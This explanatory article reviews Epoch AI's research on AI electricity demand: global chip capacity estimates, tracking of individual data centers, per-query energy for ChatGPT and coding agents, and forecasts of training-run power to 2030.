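# Epoch AI's research on the electricity demands of AI training and inference

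## How AI's electricity use is measured and how large it is now

Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute that has tracked and forecast the development of artificial intelligence since 2021. It publishes free databases of AI models, chips and data centers. AI models have become more capable as developers have used more computation to train them, and for the largest models that computation has grown about fourfold each year since 2018. The chips that do the computing need electricity, so a forecast of how capable AI will be in 2030 depends partly on how many chips companies can buy by then and whether they can get enough power to run them.

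Epoch AI estimates that, as of the end of 2025, the world's AI chips, together with the servers and buildings around them, would need about 30 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) if they all ran at full power at once, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. AI's actual electricity consumption is a separate quantity and is harder to estimate.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours (Wh). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 and Epoch AI's reference chip, is rated at 700 W, so it uses 700 Wh in an hour at full load. US data centers of all kinds consumed 176 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2023, which averages about 20 gigawatts (GW) over the year's 8,760 hours.

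Power capacity is the most electricity a site can draw at once. Average draw is lower because chips sit idle some of the time and equipment needs maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically average 60–80% of capacity, so a site with 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of capacity would average 60 to 80 MW over the year. Most of the gigawatt figures in Epoch AI's work are capacities, and reading them as consumption overstates AI's electricity use by a quarter or more.

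AI uses this power mainly for training, the computation that produces a model, and inference, which is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of AI computation) and a single chatbot response at around 10^14. One training run therefore takes about as much computation as a trillion responses. Training has also tended to concentrate electricity demand in single locations. For example, Colossus, the Memphis data center where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 3 model, had a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Inference does not need large networked clusters, so companies can spread it over many sites.

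### From the chip to the grid connection

The grid has to supply more than twice a chip's rated power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit energy research organization, shows this for the H100. The chip alone is rated at 700 W. A common server holds eight H100s, along with ordinary processors, networking and fans, and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. The overheads of a large cluster bring the figure to about 1,500 W per chip. Colossus closely matches this estimate, with 150 MW for 100,000 H100s.

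The usual measure of a data center's energy overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that no energy went to cooling, lighting or electrical losses. The industry average fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and the large AI sites of the biggest cloud companies typically stay under 1.3. Google reports about 1.1 for its own data centers, so it could save little more energy by reducing overhead.

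In December 2025 Epoch AI repeated the analysis for a newer Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, and concluded that GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip) account for about 40% of the power in a leading AI data center at peak operation. The calculation applies three multipliers in sequence, two from Nvidia's specifications and reference design and the third from industry data.

| Part of the data center | Multiplier | Running total per watt of GPU | Share of site power |
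| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | – | 1.00 W | 41% |
| Rest of the servers | 1.53 | 1.53 W | 22% |
| Other computing equipment (switches, management machines) | 1.14 | 1.74 W | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting, electrical losses | 1.4 | 2.44 W | 29% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The last multiplier, 1.4, is a peak PUE, which divides a data center's total power capacity by the capacity of its IT equipment. Ordinary PUE is the same ratio calculated from energy use over a year. Epoch AI expects the peak ratio to be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. The 1.4 is an average of two industry figures, 1.44 and 1.35. Real sites vary, partly because air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

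The H100 calculation multiplies the chip's rated power by 2.14, and the GB200 calculation multiplies it by 2.44. GB200 servers have less overhead per watt of GPU power (a factor of 1.53, compared with 1.82 for the H100), but the allowance for everything outside the server is much larger (1.6, compared with 1.18). This allowance considerably affects the worldwide total.

### Counting the world's AI chips

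No one directly measures how much electricity the world's AI uses, so Epoch AI estimates it by counting the chips that manufacturers have sold and multiplying by watts per chip. In mid-2024, the stock of Nvidia GPUs and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) had the computing power of around 4 million H100s. At 1,500 W per H100, that comes to about 6 GW.

EPRI compares this with an estimate from the research organization RAND, which started from electricity. Data centers worldwide consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 GW. RAND attributed 15% of it to servers capable of AI work, or 7 GW, and if those servers ran at 70% of capacity, their capacity was 10 GW. Epoch AI's 6 GW, carried forward at the growth rate of the time, gives about 9 GW for 2025. Two quite different routes end up close together, and the white paper took 10 GW as the starting point for its forecasts. (The International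 Energy Agency also arrived at a 15% share, but it used chip shipments, so its agreement adds less.)

Epoch AI's 30 GW estimate, published in January 2026, uses the same approach with better data. It covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI multiplies the number of each type of chip sold since 2022 by its rated power, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 gives about 12 GW for the chips alone.

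The number of chips sold is the hardest figure to estimate, because companies rarely disclose it. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip models, using its remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion in revenue from its Blackwell generation. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that would be 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

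Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company's shipments outside China through October 2025 came to 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, but its Hopper figure is too high, so its total is close to Huang's. This check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it set its Hopper prices. Still, the evidence is best for Nvidia's chips. It is much thinner for Amazon's, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in that part of the count.

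The 30 GW figure looks more like a high estimate than a low one for what AI data centers could have drawn at that moment. It includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. The multiplier of 2.5 is also uncertain. For individual sites that belong to companies like Google and Amazon, Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2, and using 1.2 instead of 1.4 everywhere would lower the multiplier to about 2.1 and the total to about 25 GW. The count leaves out small manufacturers such as Cerebras and Groq, but Epoch AI thinks including them would change little. The sales estimates are uncertain too. Most of their 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span a factor of about two from bottom to top, and some of the sales for the last quarter of 2025 are extrapolations.

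It is also almost a year old. Epoch AI's next worldwide estimate, in Ostrovsky's overview of July 2026, is only that AI uses tens of gigawatts, which the overview again compares to New York State. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Electricity demand grows more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt, but today's capacity must be well above the figure for 2025.

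### Tracking individual data centers

Since November 2025, Epoch AI has also studied individual large AI data centers. It finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then relies on three main kinds of evidence to estimate how much power each can use.

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment, which at most modern AI data centers sits on the roof or beside the walls. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so cooling capacity is a good indication of how much power the computing equipment uses. Epoch AI estimates this capacity from each cooling unit's floor space and the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates the power of the computing equipment (IT power) and multiplies it by peak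 PUE to get the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI also uses the air quality permits required for backup diesel generators, which list the number and size of the generators, and companies' statements about their own sites, including Musk's posts about xAI's data centers.

For a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, almost exactly what a permit implied. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The method can also go badly wrong, as when Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to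 fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

At the end of November 2026 the Epoch AI database covered 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power between them. These were the five largest by IT power:

| Data center | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing power (thousand H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475 |
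| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, based on the chips' specifications. New Carlisle ranks second in power but third in computing, behind Abilene, so a site's electricity use is only a rough guide to its computing power. The factors for converting computing power to electricity also go out of date quickly. By the table's figures, Colossus 2 needs about 845 W of IT power per H100-equivalent. The figure of 1,500 W worked in mid-2024, when most of the stock was H100s or chips of similar efficiency, but it would now give far too high an estimate of electricity use.

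The sites allow a rough update of the worldwide total. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the covered sites had the same share of the power, the world total would be about 44 GW, with an interval of 26 to 68 GW. This result is not an independent check on the chip counts, because the coverage figure comes from them. It is also probably too low, because the database favors newer sites, which probably do more computing per watt than the rest.

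### Consumption, and who uses the power

These methods can establish only installed capacity. Electricity statistics measure consumption, and they show much slower growth. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from all data centers rose 17% that year, and that demand from AI-focused ones rose faster. Data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so a 17% rise is about 70 terawatt-hours, or 8 GW on average. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Allowing for more efficient chips, that suggests power capacity grew by something like 15 to 20 GW.

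The two can be reconciled because a chip that starts work in November adds only two months of use to the year's consumption, many chips sold late in the year were not yet running, and those that were running drew less than their maximum power. According to Ostrovsky, AI accounts for a few percent of annual US electricity consumption, less than lighting (8%) or air conditioning (12%).

A count of chips also doesn't show who uses them or for what. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They rent much of it out, and the terms for any particular building are often secret. The users provide better evidence. OpenAI, which owns very little of its hardware, has disclosed that it used about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing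 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds, based on reported figures, that about half of OpenAI's 2025 computing went to inference and half to research and training.

OpenAI's 1.9 GW is about 6% of the 30 GW worldwide. The rest includes power used by its rivals, as well as by AI chips that do scientific computing or choose what people see on social media. The 30 GW excludes ordinary processors, which run some AI models.

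## The energy used by one ChatGPT query

The best-known figure for the energy of one ChatGPT query is 3 Wh, often described as ten times a Google search. De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, reached it by two routes. One starts from a cost model by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips (the generation before the H100), to give 13 million daily users 15 responses each. De Vries multiplied the servers by their maximum power of 6.5 kW, which gives 564 MWh a day, and divided by the 195 million responses. The result is "at most" 2.9 Wh. The qualifier matters, because Patel and Ahmad assumed that the hardware sat idle half the time. (The figure also leaves out cooling, which pushes the other way.)

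The other calculation is much weaker. Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model might cost ten times as much as a keyword search, and Google had said in 2009 that a search took 0.3 Wh. Multiplying the two gives 3 Wh, but the chairman was talking about money, and the search figure was 14 years old. The calculation assumed that a query used ten times as much energy as a Google search, which nobody had measured.

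### Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), written by Josh You, repeated the exercise in February 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. A language model computes with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it writes text in tokens of about three quarters of a word. Each token takes about two FLOP for every parameter in use. The estimate then has three steps:

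1. A response of 500 tokens (about 400 words) from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10^14 FLOP.
2. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at full speed the response would take 0.1 seconds of one chip's time. At 10% compute utilization, the share of the theoretical speed that a chip achieves in practice, it takes about 1 second. (Users wait longer than this because each chip works on many queries at once.)
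3. An H100 with its share of the server and building draws up to 1,500 W. At 70% of that, one second takes 1,050 watt-seconds, and dividing by 3,600 gives about 0.3 Wh.

The two estimates are easier to compare in chip time. In Patel and Ahmad's estimate, 28,936 chips run all day to produce 195 million responses, which is 12.8 seconds of chip time per response.

| | de Vries | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
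| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 500 |
| Input tokens | 4,000 | Negligible |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| Chip time per query | 12.8 s | 1 s |
| Power per chip | 810 W | 1,050 W |
| Energy per query | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |

Epoch AI's power per chip is the higher of the two, so the whole gap comes from chip time. Shorter responses account for a factor of 4 and the smaller model for a factor of 1.75, which together make 7. The remaining factor of 1.8 is the net effect of a faster chip, shorter inputs and different assumptions about efficiency. Response length matters most, and the newer figure for it is clearly better because Epoch AI cites a large dataset of chatbot conversations in which the average response was under 270 tokens.

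### How solid the inputs are

OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4o. Epoch AI had earlier guessed 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. For this estimate it used the top of that range, 400 billion. It also assumed that GPT-4o is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and put that share at a quarter, or 100 billion. The share is also a guess, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses a much smaller one, 37 billion of 671 billion, or about one in eighteen. Energy use rises in proportion to the parameters in use, so if GPT-4o used 50 billion, the estimate would halve to 0.15 Wh.

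The 10% utilization figure is based partly on prices. Any company can host Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, so competition should keep the price close to the cost. With H100s renting for about $2 an hour and running at full speed, the computation for a million output tokens would cost $0.22. Hosts charged $3.50 on average. Taken literally, these prices imply a utilization of about 6%, and using 6% in the GPT-4o calculation would raise the result to about 0.46 Wh.

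But the two percentages refer to different top speeds. The Llama check uses the H100's top speed for 8-bit numbers, about 2,000 trillion operations per second, and the GPT-4o estimate uses the 16-bit speed, which is half that. Roughly 6% of the 8-bit speed is about 126 trillion FLOP per second, and 10% of the 16-bit speed is 99 trillion. The price evidence therefore suggests that the chips run slightly faster than Epoch AI assumed, and faster still if the hosts made a profit. It doesn't show whether OpenAI runs GPT-4o as efficiently as other companies run Llama.

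*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, replaces the utilization guess with Nvidia's benchmark figures for how many tokens per second an H100 server produces with open models of known size. It estimates the energy per query for 10,000 random combinations of response length, server power and building overhead. For models above 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. This is good evidence that 0.3 Wh is realistic for a large model on a busy server. However, applying the result to ChatGPT assumes that GPT-4o resembles the open models, and all the study's authors work for Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main supplier of computing at the time of Epoch AI's estimate.

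The assumption that the server is busy matters. Oviedo and colleagues cite a measurement of 0.21 Wh per response for Llama 3.1 405B from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that measures the energy use of open models under realistic load. *MIT Technology Review*, whose figures the blogger Simon Willison quotes, estimated 6,706 joules, or 1.9 Wh, for the same model after doubling the measured chip energy to account for other energy use. Even without the doubling, its figure is more than four times the ML.ENERGY measurement.

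Epoch AI says that other plausible assumptions about model size, utilization and response length could put the result as low as about 0.1 Wh or as high as 1 to 4 Wh. De Vries's figure is within that range, so the disagreement is about what a typical query looks like.

Long inputs raise the energy much further. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 Wh for an input of 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages. Before answering, a language model relates every token of the input to the others, an operation called attention. Ten times as many tokens make a hundred times as many pairs, so the work of attention grows with the square of the input's length. The rest of the work grows only in proportion to length, so the total energy rises sixteenfold rather than a hundredfold. The model stores the results, so a user can ask five questions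 about one document and the model processes the document only once. Google was already accepting inputs of over a million tokens, almost certainly with more efficient methods, but Epoch AI did not know whether OpenAI used them.

### The companies' own figures

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain how the figure was calculated. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed having a real number but objected that Altman had left out a lot of information.

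Two months later, Google published a proper study, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It metered the machines that serve the company's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines on standby and building overhead used about 0.02 Wh each. The study excludes training, users' own devices and networks outside the data center. Counting only the active AI chips in Google's most efficient data centers gives 0.10 Wh, so a company could more than halve its figure by choosing what to count.

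Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year. This implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT. Part of the fall may come from Google moving ordinary prompts to smaller models. Still, the 2024 figure is a reason not to dismiss 3 Wh as absurd for the systems of 2023.

Several later estimates are also close to 0.3 Wh. Bahi (2026) found that five figures for standard chat systems in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only two of the five, Altman's and Google's, come from companies with access to the real data, and only Google's has a published method.

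### Missing definitions, medians and training

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, complains that neither company says what a typical query is, how many tokens it contains, which model answers it, or whether the figure includes web searches. Couch credits Epoch AI with stating its assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with 500 tokens can change the number.

Google's "median" is also unusual. The company calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that figure, and reports the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. That is reasonable for describing an ordinary user's experience, but calculating total energy use requires an average that includes the energy-intensive prompts.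 In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, a billion queries a day use 0.73 GWh, or an average of 0.73 Wh each, more than twice the median. Most of the difference comes from long responses. The rest is a 31% allowance for spare machines, uneven demand and networking.

Critics also point out that per-query figures leave out training. Epoch AI replies that models comparable to GPT-4o took 20 to 25 MW for about three months to train, and that GPT-4o had already been in use for nine months. Spread over those nine months at a billion messages a day, that training energy adds a little under 0.2 Wh per message. This is more than half of the 0.3 Wh per-query estimate, though the share shrinks the longer the model stays in use. Epoch AI also argues that training happens only once, so sending another message doesn't increase the energy used for it.

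This reply covers only the final training run. According to Ostrovsky, companies use many times as much computation on experiments and on models they never release. Epoch AI's current estimate, from July 2026, is about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of development energy. That is less than a microwave uses in 10 seconds, and an average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

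The evidence on manufacturing energy is rougher. TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips, used 24 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of 2.7 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the several million AI chips TSMC made in 2024 use about 1 kW each, which puts their total power use in the same range. But chips run for several years, and much of TSMC's electricity goes into other products, so making an AI chip probably takes much less energy than running it.

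### Reasoning models, video and agents

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Only a minority of people used them when Epoch AI published its estimate. In an informal test with five questions, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Later figures for energy use are much higher. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.9 Wh for responses of around 5,000 tokens. ML.ENERGY measured 7.45 Wh for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with responses averaging over 11,000 tokens.

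There is no standard multiplier for the energy that reasoning adds to a query. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a set of measurements on Blackwell chips, found that a "thinking" mode produced 21% to 75% more tokens per problem, with almost no change in energy per token. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites a case with 18 times as many tokens. The energy depends on how many reasoning tokens the model generates, a number users rarely see.

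Bahi's database gives a sense of the range across tasks:

| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 estimates |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 estimates |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 estimates |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 estimates, 9 from one modeling study |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 estimates, open models only |
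| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 person's logs |

A coding agent is a program in which a language model plans, writes and runs code by itself, and one instruction can set off dozens of calls to the model. Couch, a software developer, analyzed logs from Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The median session had five typed messages, 24 calls and 592,000 tokens. Couch estimates that it used 41 Wh and that a median working day used 1,300 Wh, about as much as an extra run of the dishwasher.

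The 150 Wh figure comes from Zeke Hausfather, a much heavier user. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in August 2026, Hausfather counted 1,138 prompts over eight weeks, which generated more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Couch's sessions average about 8 Wh per typed message, so the two figures differ by a factor of 18. Most of that gap reflects a real difference in usage, since each of Hausfather's prompts involved processing about 24 times as many tokens as one of Couch's messages.

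Couch and Hausfather know exactly how many tokens they used but have to guess the energy per token. Couch started from Epoch AI's 40 Wh for a 100,000-token input to GPT-4o and divided it among types of token according to Anthropic's prices. One of Hausfather's three methods uses Couch's factors, so that method and Couch's estimate both apply a guess about GPT-4o's size to another company's models. Prices may also be a poor guide to energy use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) metered chips directly and found that common proxies for the cost of inference don't always reflect the energy used. The largest uncertainty is the energy used to reread text that the agent has already processed, which happens at every step. This text made up 96% of Hausfather's tokens, and Hausfather had to assume that rereading it takes between 1% and 25% of the energy of reading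 new text.

Josh You suggested a check on Couch's result. Couch's usage would have cost about $17.50 a day at Anthropic's list prices, or roughly 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year would correspond to 85 MW. Josh You thought Anthropic used more than 80 MW for inference. The match is encouraging but loose, because the 80 MW figure is only a minimum and subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than they would at list prices.

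There are few direct measurements of how much energy agents use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. A commercial provider can process other customers' requests during the agent's pauses, so the difference should be smaller. No provider has published an energy figure for agents, and the November 2026 review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* calls their energy use "largely unexplored".

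0.3 Wh is still a fair figure for running a model to answer a short chat message, and most people who use AI mainly send short chat messages. But it is a poor guide to the energy used by someone who also runs agents. In an example day that Bahi constructed, with twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, a long document, two images and one agent task, the agent task takes 85% of the energy and the twenty short answers take 4%.

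### The total for ChatGPT

Epoch AI multiplied 0.3 Wh per message by the billion messages a day that ChatGPT users were sending at the end of 2024, which gives 300 MWh a day, or an average of 12.5 MW. By mid-2025 users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day, which an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. That many messages would draw an average of 31 MW at 0.3 Wh each, or 76 MW at the 0.73 Wh figure from Oviedo and colleagues, which includes long responses and spare machines.

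OpenAI has not disclosed a newer count of daily messages, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, but ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to more than a billion in August 2026. If each user still sends as many messages as before, the total is now about 3.6 billion a day, which would draw an average of 45 MW at 0.3 Wh per message or 109 MW at 0.73 Wh. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

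These totals are small compared with the 1.9 GW of capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. About half of its computing that year went to inference. If half of the 1.9 GW was also used for inference, at an average of 70% of capacity, inference drew around 670 MW. Spread over 2.5 billion messages a day, that is more than 6 Wh per message, about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate. The true message count was probably higher, which would narrow the gap somewhat. But unless messages take far more energy than the published figures, most of OpenAI's inference power must have gone to things other than short chat answers at 0.3 Wh, such as reasoning, long inputs, coding agents, images, video and machines kept in reserve.

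## Forecasts of the power needed for training and for AI as a whole by 2030

Epoch AI's main forecasts are in *Scaling Intelligence*, its August 2025 white paper for EPRI. The paper projects that by 2030 the largest training run will need 4 to 16 GW and AI data centers could exceed 100 GW of capacity worldwide, about half of it in the United States. Both figures extrapolate growth rates without accounting in detail for limits on electricity supply. More than a year later, worldwide capacity is running ahead of the forecast. The evidence on training runs is much sparser and is mixed.

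### Why power grows more slowly than computation

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. About two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on one with a capacity of about 150 MW. Since 2018, the power needed for the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year, while their compute has grown 4.2-fold a year.

The difference comes from better chips and longer runs. A run's total computation equals its power, multiplied by the computation its hardware does per unit of energy, multiplied by the time it lasts. Rearranging this gives the growth rate of power:

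power growth = compute growth / (duration growth × efficiency growth)

If compute grows 4-fold each year, runs last 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, the power needed for training grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27 a year. This is close to the measured 2.2, but the match depends on the data used. The 26% comes from a broad set of notable models since 2010. Among the ten largest models of their time, durations have grown by about 50% a year since 2018, which would lower the result to 1.9. EPRI acknowledges that the datasets behind the formula are not identical.

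### The forecast for the largest training run

For the years to 2030, Epoch AI kept the growth in compute, raised the growth in efficiency slightly and cut the growth in duration.

| | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 4.2x | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Hardware efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Run duration | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Resulting power | 2.2x | 2.6x (2.2x to 2.9x) |

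The main argument for 4.2x growth is that the trend had survived several changes in how AI works. Training methods for language models had become about three times as efficient each year for a decade, but companies had kept increasing compute. Reasoning models also need training, and they improve with more of it. The main reason for doubt is the cost of training frontier models, which had been rising 2.4-fold a year. xAI's Memphis cluster had already cost an estimated $7 billion, and five more years at that rate would bring a single cluster to about $560 billion. Epoch AI thought the growth in compute would almost certainly slow by the 2030s.

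Epoch AI's lower estimate of efficiency growth, 33% a year, is the average of the rates in two datasets. Computation per watt improved by 26% a year across 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, and by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips. Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more computation per watt than the H100, which came out two years earlier. That is an improvement of 27% a year, close to the slower of the two rates. The higher estimate, 52% a year, adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training, which in theory doubles efficiency. Spread over five years, a doubling adds about 15% a year, and 1.33 × 1.15 is roughly 1.52. Companies may not get the full doubling in practice, and they could also use it to do more computation with the same power.

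Training durations have less room to grow. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train and Grok 3 perhaps 120. If durations grew 26% a year, a 100-day run would become a 400-day run in six years. Earlier work by Epoch AI estimated that runs should last at most 14 to 15 months, because a developer who starts later, with better chips and methods, can finish at the same time with a better model. Competition probably keeps runs well below that limit. If durations grew 15% a year, runs would last about 200 days by 2030.

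Slower growth in the length of training runs raises the power forecast because a company with less time for the same computation needs more chips running at once. If run lengths kept growing by 26% a year for five years, instead of 15%, the largest run in 2030 would need more than a third less power.

To combine the assumptions, Epoch AI drew random values for all three growth rates many times and calculated the growth in power for each draw. The median was 2.6x a year, and the middle 80% of results ran from 2.2x to 2.9x. The starting point is a fitted trend line, which reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years later that gives:

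- 80 MW × 2.2^5 = 4.1 GW
- 80 MW × 2.6^5 = 9.5 GW
- 80 MW × 2.9^5 = 16.4 GW

The choice of 80 MW as the starting point matters almost as much as the growth rate. Grok 3's cluster was already at 150 MW, and starting from there would give 8 to 31 GW. Epoch AI had good reason to use the trend line, since a single record-breaking run can be far above it, but the range of 4 to 16 GW leaves out uncertainty about where the trend stood.

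A more basic problem, which Epoch AI itself points out, is that the three growth rates are not independent, because compute depends on duration. If runs stop getting longer, companies might build clusters faster to compensate, as the forecast assumes, or they might accept slower growth in compute. If clusters keep growing at the historical 2.2x a year, with efficiency and duration at the middle of their assumed ranges, compute would still grow very fast, about 3.6-fold a year (2.2 × 1.42 × 1.15). For this reason Epoch AI also shows the 2.2x trend as a more conservative forecast, which gives 4 GW, the same as the bottom of the range.

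Even 2.2x may be high. In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, the large clusters that companies and governments build for AI, the power capacity of the leading ones has grown 1.95x a year. A second calculation, based on their computing speed and the improvement in chips, gives 1.88x. Starting from 80 MW, these rates lead to only about 2 GW by 2030. The supercomputer data have the advantage of measuring clusters directly, but they include machines for scientific research that have little to do with frontier models.

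### Training runs since the forecast

The forecast implies that the largest training run will need 390 to 670 MW by the start of 2027. Colossus 2 already has enough hardware for that, with more than 1,200 MW for its computing equipment alone. In posts that appear in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI says that no data center is likely to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, after which it expects a return to trend.

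But a big data center doesn't have to host a big training run, and several companies may share it. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2. The size of recent runs is hard to establish because there is little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges. The trend of 4–5x a year therefore mostly describes models that are now almost two years old. An early sign of a break in the trend was Epoch AI's (2025) estimate that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this.

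The strongest evidence against the 4.2x assumption comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Some of these models set performance records, and Kaplan attributes their efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so at 4.2x a year the largest run should have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 by February 2026, at least 17 times as much as most of the year's Claude models.

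A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 50 MW if it lasted 100 days on H100s, and less on newer chips. At 35% compute utilization, which is typical for training, an H100 does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the run would need about 33,000 of them. (The same calculation gives about 170 MW for a 120-day run of Grok 3's size, reasonably close to the actual 150 MW.) An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, so a run like this would use less than 4% of it.

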